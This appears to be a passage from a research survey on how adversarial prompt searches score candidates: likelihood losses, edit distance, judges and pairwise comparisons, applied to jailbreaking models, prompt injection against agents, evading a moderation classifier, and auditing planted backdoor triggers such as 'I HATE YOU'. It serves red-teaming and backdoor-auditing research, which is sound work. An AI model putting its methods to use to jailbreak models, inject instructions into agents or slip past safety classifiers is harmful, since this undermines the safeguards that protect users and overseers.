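A searcher who can read probabilities can replace edit distance with target likelihood, the probability that the model assigns to the target response. The usual loss is its negative logarithm. *Claudini* (2026), a project in which AI agents designed new prompt searches, writes it as a sum over the $T$ tokens of the target:

$$\mathcal{L}(x)=-\sum_{i=1}^{T}\log p(y_i\mid x,y_1,\ldots,y_{i-1})$$

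This loss changes smoothly where edit distance jumps or stays still, so it can fall long before any sampled reply looks different.

Likelihood is a good measure when the target is an exact string. The prompt with the lowest loss for "I HATE YOU" is by definition the one most likely to make the model start its reply with those words. The search may still find a prompt that asks the model to repeat the string, as it did for Skapars and colleagues, but a lower loss still means a higher success rate.

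The likelihood of a target string can mislead when the string stands in for a class of responses. Most published searches with this loss look for prompts that make a model comply with requests it would normally refuse. Nobody can list every compliant answer, so the searcher usually picks a short agreeing opening, such as "Sure, here is", and hopes the model will go on to comply.

Suppose a model refuses to write limericks, and the searcher's target is "Sure, here is a limerick about a goat". Let $p$ be the probability that the reply starts with the target, $a$ the success rate among replies that do, and $b$ the success rate among replies that don't. The overall success rate is

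$$s = p\,a + (1-p)\,b$$

The loss measures only $p$, so it will mislead if $a$ is low (the model agrees and then writes no limerick) or if $b$ is high (the model writes the limerick without announcing it). Edit distance to the same opening has the same weakness, since it also compares the reply with one chosen string.

### How well did low loss predict success?

Several groups measured this in 2024, mostly with Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a 2023 method that requires full access to the model. GCG uses gradients to propose token replacements, then continues from the candidate with the lowest loss.

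*Don't Say No* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2024) reports a pilot experiment that ran GCG for 500 steps and measured the success rates of 50 candidates every 25 steps. The most successful candidate was not the one with the lowest loss, either in the final batch or overall. This is fairly weak evidence against the loss, because even a good proxy would often fail to identify the best of 50 candidates with similar losses.

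Liao and Sun (*AmpleGCG*, 2024) tested every candidate that GCG had considered, instead of only the one with the lowest loss. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, this raised the share of 30 requests with at least one working prompt from 20 to 77 per cent. They conclude that loss is not a good guide for choosing a prompt.

But testing every candidate allows many attempts, so some of the increase would have happened with any loss. Each request had roughly 200,000 candidates, and when any of them worked, typically about 12,300 did. Averaged over all 30 requests, a candidate picked at random would therefore have worked about 5 per cent of the time. The lowest-loss candidate worked 20 per cent of the time, so the loss was a useful guide but still missed most of the opportunities. Liao and Sun also say that candidates with lower loss were more likely to work.

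*Jailbreaking as a Reward Misspecification Problem* (Xie, Gao and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar pattern on Vicuna-13B. Prompts with high loss generally failed, but many with a loss below 0.3 failed too, so low loss did not separate successes from failures. The loss had an AUROC of 0.82, meaning that a randomly chosen success would have a lower loss than a randomly chosen failure 82% of the time. Guessing would give an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect separation would give 1.

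The paper's own score, ReGap, reached 0.97. It compares the probability of the target with that of the model's normal, harmless reply, adjusting both for their probabilities under a reference model without the safety training. The test of success favored ReGap, because it counted any response without a common refusal phrase as a success, and the normal reply to a harmful request is usually a refusal. The test may also have made the ordinary loss look better than it is, since a reply that agrees to the request but then says nothing useful would count as a success.

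The loss looks like a much worse proxy under a stricter success criterion. Zhu, Amos and colleagues (2024), in *AdvPrefix*, ran GCG against four models and labelled 800 responses by hand. A response counted as a success only if it was complete, realistic and on topic. About 90 per cent failed on each model, and the failure rate stayed above 80 per cent even among the prompts with the lowest loss. As the loss fell, direct refusals became rarer, but incomplete and unfaithful answers became more common.

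The measured success rate depends heavily on the judge. On Gemma-2, it was about 10 per cent according to hand labels but nearly 40 per cent according to a commonly used automatic judge. Someone who relied on that judge could have believed the loss was working fairly well.

### A good opening followed by a retreat

Zhu and colleagues then skipped the search. They wrote the target opening directly into the model's reply, which makes $p$ equal to 1 and the loss zero, and let the model continue. The refusals disappeared, but the success rate was not much higher than before, so $a$ must have been low, which no improvement in the search could have fixed.

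In one of their examples, the reply promises a tutorial and stops there. In another, it turns a dangerous request into gardening advice. Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2025), in *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, show a similar case, in which GCG raised the probability of the opening above 60 per cent but Gemma 1.1 7B went on to write something harmless. They call the loss "inconsistent", meaning that improving it does not guarantee more success, however good the search is.

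Models seem to differ in how they fail. In a later experiment by Zhu and colleagues, Llama-2 refused outright in 72 per cent of cases and gave an unfaithful answer in 15 per cent. Gemma-2, a newer model, refused in 4 per cent but gave an unfaithful answer in 68 per cent. Zhu and colleagues suspect that developers have trained newer models to recover after opening with agreement. If so, the standard target has become a worse proxy partly because it is so widely used.

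### An opening the model would not choose

The target may also be a phrase that the model rarely uses. Llama-3 tends to begin its responses with "Here" and rarely with "Sure". When Zhu and colleagues shortened the start of the target from "Sure, here" to "Here", GCG reached lower losses and higher success rates.

They went on to choose openings separately for each model and request, favouring those that the model already found fairly likely and tended to follow with a full answer. In terms of the formula, they looked for openings with a high $a$ and a $p$ that was easy to raise. The table gives success rates when GCG could change 20 or 40 tokens of the prompt:

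| Model | Usual opening, 20 tokens | Usual opening, 40 tokens | Chosen opening, 20 tokens | Chosen opening, 40 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 13.0% | 26.1% | 24.0% | 38.6% |
| Llama-3 8B | 12.8% | 16.4% | 54.6% | 69.7% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 16.8% | 16.5% | 45.0% | 53.5% |
| Gemma-2 9B | 11.2% | 9.5% | 42.0% | 51.0% |

Doubling the number of tokens generally lowered the final loss. With the usual opening, this brought little or no extra success on the three newer models, but with the chosen openings it added about 9 to 15 percentage points on every model. This is some of the best evidence that the target string, more than the search, was holding the success rate down. (The same judge helped to choose the openings and scored the results, but Zhu and colleagues report that the gains also held with three other judges.)

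Sitawarin, Mu and colleagues (2024), in *PAL*, noticed that Llama-2-7B nearly always starts its reply with a space token, which the standard target left out. Adding the space to the target raised the rate at which GCG got the model to produce the target word for word, from 56 to 76 per cent.

Producing the target word for word was also a poor measure of what they wanted. On one version of GPT-3.5, 37 of 50 searches succeeded by human judgement, but only six of the 37 had produced the exact target. In the other 31, success came from the $b$ term. Some replies differed only in small ways, such as "Sure, here's" for "Sure, here is", and others went straight to the content. The two measures could even rank models in opposite orders:

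| Model | Exact target | Success by human judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 38% | 48% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (0613) | 28% | 78% |

If the target says "here is" and the model replies "here's", edit distance penalizes the difference less than likelihood does, because the two are only two edits apart. If a model strongly prefers the contraction, "is" may be very unlikely after "here", and the likelihood loss will be high even though the reply is almost identical to the target. Both losses are high when the reply goes straight to the content.

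A fixed target can hinder a prompt search even when the search doesn't use likelihood. In *Persona-Conditioned Adversarial Prompting* (2026), a language model wrote the prompts, and its instructions included a target opening for the response. Some of the models used to write prompts concentrated on forcing that opening. Removing it from the instructions raised the success rate on Granite 3.3 8B from 81.2 to 98.7 per cent and cut the average number of queries from about 261 to 169.

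### One unlikely token

The loss can also be low when the model will probably never start the target. Programs often report the loss as an average per token, and the targets in a widely used set of requests are about 18 tokens long. Suppose one prompt gives the first token a probability of 0.001 and each of the other 17 a probability of 0.99, for an average loss of 0.39. A second prompt gives each of the 18 tokens a probability of 0.6, for a higher average loss of 0.51.

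The first prompt has the lower loss, but its reply starts with "Sure" only once in a thousand tries, compared with 60 per cent of the time for the second prompt. If the model always picks the most probable token, the second prompt produces the whole target every time and the first never does.

Averaging, which Zhou and colleagues blame, can't be the whole explanation, because dividing by 18 doesn't change the order of two prompts with the same target. The first prompt really is more likely to produce the entire string when the model samples its words, at about 8 in 10,000 against 1 in 10,000, but the searcher doesn't need the entire string. The first word often determines whether the model refuses, and the loss gives it no more weight than the eighteenth.

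Averaging the loss over tokens makes a poor result look good. If the threshold of 0.3 in the study by Xie and colleagues was a per-token average, an 18-token target just below it would have a total loss of about 5.4 and a probability of about half a per cent. Some of their low-loss failures may have been prompts that almost never produced the target.

Liao and Sun found direct signs of this. Among candidates that failed despite a low loss, the loss was much higher on the first token than on later ones. Zhou and colleagues responded by giving the early tokens more weight. *Jailbreaking LLMs Without Gradients or Priors* (2026) goes further, adding a large penalty from the point where the model's most probable token differs from the target. Both changes should help a model start the target response, but neither can stop it from refusing afterwards.

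### When the loss keeps falling and success does not

More recent work has tracked both the loss and the success rate through a whole search. Xiao (2026), in *TACS*, used 20 requests to search for a single piece of text that would work when added to many requests, and evaluated it on a benchmark of 200. On Llama-3-8B, the loss fell throughout the 500 steps, but the success rates of both GCG and a newer method, GJO, had largely levelled off by about step 350.

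Xiao blames always keeping the candidate with the lowest current loss. TACS scores the same kind of candidates but gives extra weight to the start of the target and adds an estimate of how much further improvement each candidate allows. With the same number of steps, TACS succeeded on 96.0 per cent of requests, compared with 61.5 per cent for GJO and 20.5 per cent for GCG, even though its loss was not always the lowest of the three.

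The target in this experiment had only two tokens, so the overall likelihood could not easily mask an unlikely token. The success curve could have levelled off because the model retreated after a good opening. Ordinary overfitting could also explain it, if Xiao measured success on the 200 evaluation requests but computed the loss on the 20 used in the search. In that case the text was becoming better suited to those 20 requests and no better for others.

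*Claudini* separates these two explanations more clearly. Its agents designed searches against a safety classifier from OpenAI, and the target was simply the classifier's "safe" verdict, so producing the target was nearly the same as succeeding. Each method optimised its prompt on one request, and the researchers then tested it on 40 others:

| Method | Success on new requests | Loss on new requests | Loss on the training request |
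|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-designed, run 2 | 80% | 0.23 | 0.13 |
| Agent-designed, run 1 | 75% | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| I-GCG | 48% | 0.91 | 0.02 |
| MAC | 40% | 1.02 | 0.03 |
| TAO | 30% | 1.23 | 0.01 |

The loss on new requests ranks the five methods in the same order as their success rates. The training loss is misleading, because TAO has the lowest training loss but also the lowest success rate. Likelihood was therefore a good measure for a target this close to the success criterion, as long as the researchers computed it on requests that the search had not used.

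The copying problem arose in another *Claudini* experiment, where the task was to make a model produce ten random tokens from a fifteen-token prompt. Within eight attempts, an agent running GPT-5.5 noticed that it could put the target in the starting prompt. This gave an average loss of 0.04 on new targets, the lowest of any version in the comparison. On a more realistic task with a different model, the same version did worse than the best of the older methods after tuning.

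Keeping only the final prompt can also discard working prompts found earlier in the search. *GCG Attack On A Diffusion LLM* (2026) applied GCG to a language model that fills in its reply over several passes instead of writing from left to right. In the most successful version of the attack, the share of searches that found a working prompt at some point was 11 percentage points higher than the share that ended with one.

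### Changing only the score

All these comparisons leave some doubt about whether the loss or the rest of the search was at fault. Wu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ECHO*, addressed this by keeping the search the same and changing only the score. They ran it on 100 harmful requests to Llama-2-7B-Chat with four scores:

- a random number, which gives the search no guidance
- the share of the request's main words that appear in the reply
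- the likelihood of the opening "Sure, here is"
- HarmSig, a small model trained to rate how far the whole reply fulfils the harmful request

Two separate judges assessed the results. StrongREJECT rates each reply from 0 to 1, and HarmBench gives a yes-or-no verdict.

| Score used in the search | Seconds per request | Mean StrongREJECT score | HarmBench success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 73.96 | 0.062 | 1% |
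| Keyword | 74.48 | 0.099 | 2% |
| Likelihood of the opening | 81.90 | 0.253 | 8% |
| HarmSig | 81.80 | 0.793 | 59% |

Likelihood did better than random scoring but far worse than HarmSig, even though it needed access to probabilities and HarmSig needed only text. The size of the gap may be specific to this search. Wu and colleagues had tuned the search's mix of prompt changes to raise HarmSig scores, which gave HarmSig an advantage. GCG might have made better use of likelihood because it can follow the likelihood's gradient.

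The likelihood searches might also have stopped too early. By default, the search stops once a score reaches 0.8, and with Wu and colleagues' rescaling of the likelihood, a four-token opening would reach 0.8 at a probability of only about one in two million. Random scores would also have passed 0.8 almost immediately, yet searches using them took nearly as long as the others, so Wu and colleagues probably switched this rule off for the comparison.

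The keyword result is the most relevant to edit distance. Two successes in 100 instead of one could easily be chance, so matching words gave the search almost no useful direction. This is because a refusal can match the words too. If the request is "Write a limerick about a goat", the refusal "I can't write a limerick about a goat" contains all its main words and gets a perfect score.

Wu and colleagues did not test edit distance, and their keyword score compares the reply with the request, not with a target response. But both metrics measure the reply's wording rather than what it does, so the result suggests that matching words is a poor guide when the searcher wants any response of a certain kind. The result has little bearing on a search for an exact string, where only the wording matters.

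Geisler and colleagues also changed only the objective, but within GCG. They replaced the likelihood of the opening with a judge's rating of sampled replies, which raised the success rate on Llama-3-8B from 35 to 73 per cent. The success rate also rose on all four other models. The same judge guided the search and decided what counted as success, so an independent judge might have found a smaller gain.

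### What the loss is still good for

Likelihood is still useful. It beat random scoring in *ECHO*, and its AUROC of 0.82 is well above guessing. High loss is more informative than low loss, since a prompt that leaves an agreeing opening very unlikely will usually get a refusal. This helps most at the start of a search, when every sampled reply is a refusal and a success test gives every prompt the same score.

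In tests of GCG by Geisler and colleagues, the likelihood was much better for proposing replacements than for choosing among them. Random proposals were consistently worse than proposals based on the likelihood's gradient. But even random proposals beat ordinary GCG by a wide margin when the judge-based objective chose among them. Using the likelihood gradient for proposals and the judge-based objective for selection worked well.

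They also tracked one search on Llama-3-8B. The loss on the opening fell at first, and a sampled reply succeeded at step 7. By step 17, the model's most probable reply also succeeded. After that, the loss on the opening rose again while successes became more frequent, because the search had found responses that worked without the opening. A search guided only by the likelihood would have scored those later steps as worse.

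A searcher who can see only the text of replies misses the guidance that the target's likelihood gives early in the search. While every reply is still a refusal, edit distance to "Sure, here is" can only rank refusals against each other, even if that opening is becoming a thousand times more likely.

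## What do scores that measure success itself offer, and what do they cost?

A search needs a score that responds to small improvements in the prompt and ranks prompts roughly by their true success rates. A smooth success score does both. Other scores can do only one of these. The number of Es in a reply changes with almost every edit to the prompt, but maximising it would bring the search no closer to the target. An exact-match test never ranks a failure above a success, but it gives nearly every prompt a zero, so it misses most small improvements.

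| Score | Does it respond to small improvements? | Does it rank prompts as true success would? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match on one reply | No | Yes, but nearly all prompts tie | One reply |
| Edit distance | Only if replies improve in parts | Not reliably | Few replies if they vary little, thousands if they vary a lot |
| Target likelihood | Yes, even before any reply changes | Yes for an exact string, less well for a class of replies | Access to probabilities |
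| Success rate | Yes, once some replies succeed | Yes | Many replies per prompt |
| Judge score | Yes, if the judge recognises partial progress | Only as well as the judge does | A second model |
| Pairwise comparison | Yes, if the comparing model can tell the prompts apart | Mostly, with a capable model | At least one extra query per change |

Success rate is the obvious choice, since it is what the searcher wants to raise. But distinguishing a success rate of 20 per cent from 40 per cent by two standard errors takes about 40 replies per prompt, and distinguishing 2 per cent from 4 per cent takes about 580.

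### Counting hits and measuring distance

Even when successes are rare, counting them can be far cheaper than measuring edit distance. Suppose a prompt never produces the target, and its replies are 200 edits away on average, with a standard deviation of 150. (Replies of a few hundred characters to a ten-character target would look roughly like this.) A change to the prompt then makes the model give the exact target with probability $p$ and an unrelated reply, as before, the rest of the time. The new mean distance is

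$$(1-p)\times200$$

With $p=0.02$, the mean falls from 200 to 196. The searcher has to detect this 4-point drop in replies whose distances have a variance of

$$(1-p)(150^2+200^2)-\big[(1-p)\times200\big]^2\approx22{,}800$$

For the drop to equal two standard errors, the standard error must be 2, which takes $22{,}800/2^2$, or about 5,700 replies. This figure understates the number needed, because it treats the old mean of 200 as known. Even with that many replies, a searcher who accepts only measured drops of at least two standard errors would miss the improvement about half the time.

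Suppose the searcher counts only exact matches, and the new prompt produces the target in 2 per cent of replies. The chance of seeing no match in $n$ replies is $0.98^n$, which falls below 5 per cent at 149 replies. One match is enough to show that the new prompt is better, since the old one never produced the target.

The gap in the number of replies needed widens as successes get rarer. When $p$ is small, a 95 per cent chance of at least one match takes about $3/p$ replies, while detecting the drop in distance takes about $2.25/p^2$. At $p=0.001$, these are 3,000 and more than two million replies, respectively.

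Most of the noise in the average distance comes from the varying lengths of failed replies, so cutting each reply to the target's length removes most of it. If the failures then had a mean distance of 9 and a standard deviation of 0.7, about 255 replies would be enough. If every failure had the same distance, 196 would be enough.

### When edit distance wins

Edit distance needs fewer replies than counting hits when no reply matches the target but replies still get closer to it. Suppose the target has ten characters, the searcher cuts every reply to ten characters, and even the better of two prompts has a one in a billion chance of producing the whole target. Replies to the first prompt are 9 edits away on average and replies to the second are 8, with a standard deviation of 1 for both. With eight replies from each prompt, the difference is two standard errors, while counting hits would take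 billions of replies to tell the prompts apart.

This advantage depends on low noise and on the locality assumption. With whole replies and a standard deviation of 150, detecting the same one-character difference would take 180,000 replies from each prompt.

The searcher doesn't have to decide in advance which case applies. A program can check each reply for an exact match and measure the edit distance to the target for the rest, without extra queries.

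### Probabilities from an interface

Target likelihood can guide a search even when no reply matches the target, fully or partly, and for a time searchers could obtain it from some closed models. *Query-Based Adversarial Prompt Generation* (Hayase, Borevkovic and colleagues, 2024) used it to search for prompts that made OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct produce exact strings. Around September 2023, OpenAI had stopped returning the probability of a chosen text, but the researchers could still reconstruct it from other features of the interface, at a higher cost.

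The experiment covered 574 target strings with a limit of $1 each. The search succeeded on 79.6 per cent of them for at most 10 cents per string, and on 86.0 per cent for at most 20 cents. The whole experiment cost $80.

The score also varied little between measurements. Hayase and colleagues measured one prompt's loss 1,000 times and found a standard deviation of 0.068, while the losses of the best and worst prompts held by the search usually differed by at least 3. A single measurement could therefore rank many of the prompts correctly, although each measurement took several requests.

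However, 28 per cent of the strings needed no search, because the starting prompts repeated the target as often as it would fit and the model carried on repeating it. When Hayase and colleagues started from random prompts instead, the search succeeded on only 2 of the first 20 strings. On that budget, a precise score with both properties did not make up for a poor starting point, and an auditor looking for a hidden trigger can't start from the repeated target.

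Even with the model set to pick its most probable token each time, about 10 per cent of the successful prompts failed to produce the target on a second try, because the interface's probabilities shifted slightly between requests.

Some services return a graded score alongside a yes-or-no verdict, which helps a searcher in the same way. OpenAI's content-moderation service returned a number between 0 and 1 for each category of harmful text. Hayase and colleagues minimised the sum of these numbers and, after 2,000 requests, found a 20-token addition that left 99.2 per cent of new harmful strings unflagged. The service missed about a third of the strings without any addition, so the gain was smaller than the 99.2 per cent suggests.

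In March 2024, OpenAI changed its interface so that the original way of reconstructing probabilities no longer worked. A slower way was still possible that May, but a searcher with strict text-only access can't use either method.

### Asking the model to compare two inputs

Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box Optimization of LLM Outputs by Asking for Directions*, found a substitute that needs only text. Their hill-climbing search prompts the target model to compare the old and new versions of an input, and keeps the one the model picks as closer to the goal.

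As a search gradually altered a picture of a dog, they first tried asking Qwen2.5-VL-72B, an open model that accepts images, to rate its confidence that the picture contained a dog on a scale of 1 to 100. Nearly all of its answers were 0, 5 or 95, even though the model's internal score was changing gradually.

Comparisons worked much better. When the model judged which of two versions was less likely to contain a dog, its answers followed the internal scores well on average. It wrongly preferred the new version only when the two scores were close. Its more common error was rejecting a real improvement, which slows a hill climber but doesn't move it to a worse version.

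Zhang and colleagues then used comparisons for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI system reads, such as an email, to make it do something its user did not ask for. The table shows how often the hidden instruction worked:

| Target model | Before the search | Search using probabilities | Search using comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 42.1% | 61.4% | 75.0% |
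| GPT-4o mini | 32.1% | 85.7% | 87.5% |
| GPT-4o | 23.2% | 76.8% | 75.0% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 28.6% | Not available | 55.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 26.8% | Not available | 62.5% |

There were 56 test cases, so the searches differed by a single case on each of the two GPT models. The search using comparisons therefore did about as well here as the one using probabilities, with much less access to the model.

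Searches using comparisons did worse on images. When the goal was to stop Qwen2.5-VL-72B from recognising what a picture showed, the search succeeded on 47.4 per cent of pictures using comparisons and 82.5 per cent using probabilities. For the 3-billion-parameter version, the figures were 5.3 and 93.0 per cent. When comparing pictures, the smaller model always chose the first one, even after the researchers swapped the order, so its answers contained no information.

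Zhang and colleagues conclude that more capable models are easier to attack this way because they are better at making comparisons. The results for the Qwen family support this, but others don't. With comparisons alone, the image search succeeded less often on Claude Opus 4 than on the smaller Claude Haiku 3.5. In a test of whether models would comply with harmful requests, its success rate was 100 per cent on Claude Sonnet 3.5 but only 40 per cent on the newer Claude Sonnet 4. GPT-4o mini consistently refused to make comparisons in that test, which left the search with no signal.

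The experiments also lack a random-search baseline. On GPT-4.1 mini, 28 per cent of the harmful requests succeeded before any search, and the search took 4.9 queries on average to reach 98 per cent. With so few steps, keeping random changes without comparing them might have done nearly as well.

Zhang and colleagues did not test backdoored models. A comparison relies on the model's ability to predict its own behaviour, and a model may be unable to predict what a planted trigger will make it do. A question that contains the whole trigger might also set off the backdoor, so that the searcher gets "I HATE YOU" in place of an answer. (That would at least end the search.)

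### Letting a second model judge

If the target model can't or won't compare prompts, another model can. In *Learning to Inject*, Chen, Zhang and Tramèr (2026) trained a small model to write prompt injections against AI agents, models that can act through tools such as email or online banking. An attempt succeeded only if the agent carried out the exact action the attacker wanted, and nearly all early attempts failed.

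They therefore added a second reward. GPT-4o mini read each new attempt alongside the best one so far and judged which was more likely to work. The probability it gave to the new attempt became part of the reward, so two failures could get different scores. To see what this contributed, Chen and colleagues removed the comparisons, the training, or both:

| Version | Success on GPT-4.1-nano | Success on GPT-5-nano |
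|---|---|---|
| Full method | 97.69% | 36.57% |
| Without comparisons | 95.14% | 25.00% |
| Without training | 88.32% | 19.44% |
| Without either | 90.51% | 17.36% |

The comparisons made little difference on the easier target, GPT-4.1-nano, because successes were common enough to guide the training by themselves. On GPT-5-nano, the comparisons added more than 11 percentage points. They helped mainly when the attacking model could learn from many of them. Without training, they added only about 2 points on GPT-5-nano and may have slightly hurt results on GPT-4.1-nano.

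GPT-4o mini was not given the target's reply, so its comparisons only predicted what would work. If the predictions are wrong, the search still gets a smooth signal, but it moves toward text that GPT-4o mini rates highly. Chen and colleagues limited this risk by adjusting the weight of the comparisons during training, so that they wouldn't outweigh real successes once those appeared. *PromptOps* (Kleinkop et al., 2026) notes that the signal in Prompt Duel Optimizer, which improves ordinary prompts through pairwise contests, also depends on the quality of the model that judges them.

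A judge can instead read the reply and give it a graded score. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026) describes a four-level scale that gives 1.0 to a strong match with the wanted behaviour, 0.5 to a partial match, 0.2 to a weak or ambiguous one, and 0 to no match. In *Value Probes* (2026), a judge rates from 0 to 100 how far a model's replies have moved toward the behaviour an auditor is looking for.

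Both sets of instructions are meant to make the score hard to game. On the four-level scale, a reply's score depends on what the reply does, not its exact wording, and a second model scores the same replies again. The *Value Probes* judge gives credit only for what the target model wrote, so an auditor can't raise the score just by asking for the behaviour.

Such rules matter more in a search than in an ordinary evaluation, because a search keeps the candidates that the judge overrates. A judge may agree well with people on average and still pick the wrong one of several similar candidates. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) examines this problem for both ratings and comparisons. Small differences are also easy to lose when training a judge, so Wu and colleagues trained HarmSig, the scorer that did best in their comparison, on averaged ratings instead of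 yes-or-no labels.

### Learning from rare successes

A search can sometimes work without partial credit, as long as a few attempts succeed. In *PISmith*, Yin, Geng and colleagues (2026) also trained a model to write prompt injections, but with a yes-or-no reward. Their main target was Meta-SecAlign-8B, which its developers had trained to ignore injected instructions.

Ordinary reinforcement learning failed in two ways. The algorithm compares several attempts at the same task, so it learns nothing when they all fail. When an attempt did succeed, the attacking model soon started producing near copies of it and stopped exploring. Yin, Geng and colleagues added a bonus for variety, largest while successes were rare, and gave each rare success more weight.

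Both changes together raised the average success rate of a single attempt from 5 to 87 per cent. The variety bonus alone raised it to 57 per cent, and the extra weight alone to 9. The reward was the same yes-or-no test throughout, so the poor early results came largely from how the algorithm used the score. When a success test seems too sparse, improving the search algorithm may therefore help more than switching to a smoother loss.

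None of this helps if no attempt succeeds. *Climbing the Hill* (Yin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) trained PISmith directly against two stronger OpenAI models, GPT-5.6-Luna and GPT-5.6-Terra, and PISmith's success rate stayed at zero on both.

To fix this, they used a curriculum, which trains the attacking model against easier targets first. After training against GPT-5-nano, the attacking model still failed in all 1,800 attempts on GPT-5.6-Terra. After further training against GPT-5.6-Luna, it succeeded on GPT-5.6-Terra in 1.9 per cent of attempts, which was enough for it to learn from. Continued training then raised the share of test cases with at least one success in ten attempts to 45.0 per cent. Without the GPT-5.6-Luna stage, the same final training reached 1.6 per cent.

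Those first successes came from only 11 of the 180 training tasks, so most groups of ten attempts at that stage still contained only failures. Yin, Jin and colleagues acknowledge that 1,800 failures do not prove that success was impossible. The true success rate could have been as high as about one in 600.

The choice of easier target made a large difference. An attacking model that started on GPT-5-nano eventually succeeded against GPT-5.6-Luna within ten attempts in 87.5 per cent of cases, but one that started on GPT-4o mini succeeded in only 1.4 per cent. What it had learned on GPT-4o mini hardly ever worked on the stronger model. Each stage also takes many queries, and Yin, Jin and colleagues could not afford to run a stage against GPT-5.6-Sol, the most robust model in the family.

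An auditor looking for a planted trigger has no obvious curriculum, because other models don't contain the same trigger. The nearest equivalent may be a partial trigger, since these raised the success rate in experiments by Bullwinkel and colleagues.

### Credit for completed stages

Some goals have natural stages, and a score can give credit for each one. Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *METAPI*, describe a tool that turns ordinary tests of AI agents into tests of prompt injection. When the goal is a particular action, it sorts each attempt into one of four stages:

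- the agent takes no relevant action
- the agent uses a different tool from the one the attacker wants
- the agent uses the right tool but gets a detail wrong
- the agent uses the right tool with the right details

Only the last counts as success. Like edit distance, this score gives credit for near misses, but it measures nearness by what the agent does rather than how its reply is spelled.

A score that gives credit for near misses can still reward an attack that had no effect. Suppose an attacker wants an agent to book a table for eight o'clock, and the user has already asked for one at seven. The agent will use the booking tool to reserve a table for seven even if the attack does nothing, and this looks like a near miss. Wang and colleagues therefore score each attempt relative to a normal run, so that ordinary behaviour scores zero. A search based on edit distance can similarly reward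 stock replies that happen to resemble the target.

They also prefer fixed rules to judges, because rules give more stable results. A program could check the action and its details for 149 of the 183 attacks, and the other 34 needed a language model to judge them.

The search ran for at most 12 rounds. Depending on the benchmark, 71 to 76 per cent of the attacks reached the final stage, and those took a median of 3 to 5.5 rounds. When Wang and colleagues reran the undefended agents from the beginning, 44 to 50 per cent of the attacks succeeded. Some of the earlier successes may have been lucky, since one full success was enough. The agent could also take a different path on the second run and never read the planted text. The two sets of figures also don't cover exactly the same tasks.

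Wang and colleagues did not compare the staged score with a yes-or-no test, so it is unclear how much the staged score helped. Such a score also requires a goal with stages that somebody can list and check, and a search for the "I HATE YOU" trigger has no such stages.

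## How can a searcher tell that the loss is misleading, and what can be changed?

An auditor searching for the trigger of a suspected "I HATE YOU" backdoor may have no better loss than edit distance. The loss will probably fall during the search whether or not the prompts are getting closer to the trigger, so the auditor needs checks that don't rely on it.

### Plant a trigger and search for it

The most direct check is to search for a trigger that the auditor already knows. The auditor fine-tunes a copy of the model to write a harmless phrase, such as "I LIKE TEA", whenever a chosen string appears. After confirming that the string works, the auditor runs the search as if the string were unknown. If the search can't find this trigger, its failure to find another one is very little evidence that no other trigger exists.

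An auditor can sometimes plant a trigger even in a closed model. In *BAIT*, Shen, Cheng and colleagues planted triggers in three OpenAI models through the company's fine-tuning service, using 200 examples per model and poisoning a tenth of them. If the provider doesn't offer fine-tuning, the auditor has to plant the trigger in an open model, which gives weaker evidence about the suspect model.

The planted triggers should differ in length, rarity and position, because repeated tests of one trigger are not independent. Some should come from training that included near misses. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) tried a different detection method on four trigger designs, each trained twice. When the attacker left the early layers untouched to hide the trigger, the method missed two of the eight models, both with the same trigger design.

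The auditor should also hold out some planted triggers while tuning the search. The Trojan Detection Challenge did this by disclosing the triggers for only 20 of its 100 target strings, as *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* describes.

A searcher should count a planted trigger as found only if the recovered string produces the target, because resemblance to the trigger is a poor substitute. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* reports that in that challenge, three standard search methods scored between 0.105 and 0.131 for resemblance, less than the 0.14 that random sentences scored by sharing a few words with the trigger by chance.

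### Check the order of the best prompts

The copy with the planted trigger also lets the auditor compare loss with success, since prompts containing different parts of the trigger may succeed at different rates. Suppose ten prompts give these results:

| Prompt | Loss | Success rate | Rank by loss | Rank by success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.41 | 30% | 1 | 2 |
| B | 0.44 | 22% | 2 | 4 |
| C | 0.47 | 38% | 3 | 1 |
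| D | 0.50 | 26% | 4 | 3 |
| E | 0.62 | 15% | 5 | 5 |
| F | 0.68 | 11% | 6 | 6 |
| G | 0.74 | 8% | 7 | 7 |
| H | 0.81 | 5% | 8 | 8 |
| I | 0.88 | 2% | 9 | 9 |
| J | 0.95 | 0% | 10 | 10 |

Spearman's rank correlation is 1 if the two rankings agree completely and averages 0 if they are unrelated. With $n$ prompts and a difference $d_i$ between the two ranks of each prompt, it is

$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

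The squared rank differences add up to $1+4+4+1=10$, all from the top four prompts, A to D. Over all ten prompts, $\rho=1-60/990\approx0.94$, but over A to D alone, $\rho=1-60/60=0$. The loss ranks 42 of the 45 possible pairs correctly, but only three of the six pairs among A to D, the rate expected by chance.

A search keeps only its best-scoring prompts, so it matters most that the loss ranks the top scorers correctly. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Whether or Where?* that the highest-scoring of 64 candidates comes from the top 1 per cent of scores about half the time. A loss that ranks prompts poorly in that range can still look good on average.

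The same problem occurs in machine translation. *Tangled up in BLEU* (Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn, 2020) re-examines a finding that, for seven of 18 language pairs, the correlation between automatic scores and human ratings fell toward zero or below when only the best four systems were compared. It also shows that a few outliers can inflate the correlation. For English to Kazakh, removing two of the eleven systems cut the correlation for TER, a score based on edit distance, from 0.94 to 0.55. In a prompt search, very bad prompts can likewise inflate the correlation between the loss and the quality of the responses.

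Four prompts are too few for a real test, because a random order would still give a correlation of at least 0.8 one time in six. Mathur and colleagues found that two scores agreed perfectly with human ratings on the systems ranked second to fifth but disagreed completely on the top four. With about 50 of the lowest-loss prompts, the standard error of the correlation falls to roughly 0.14.

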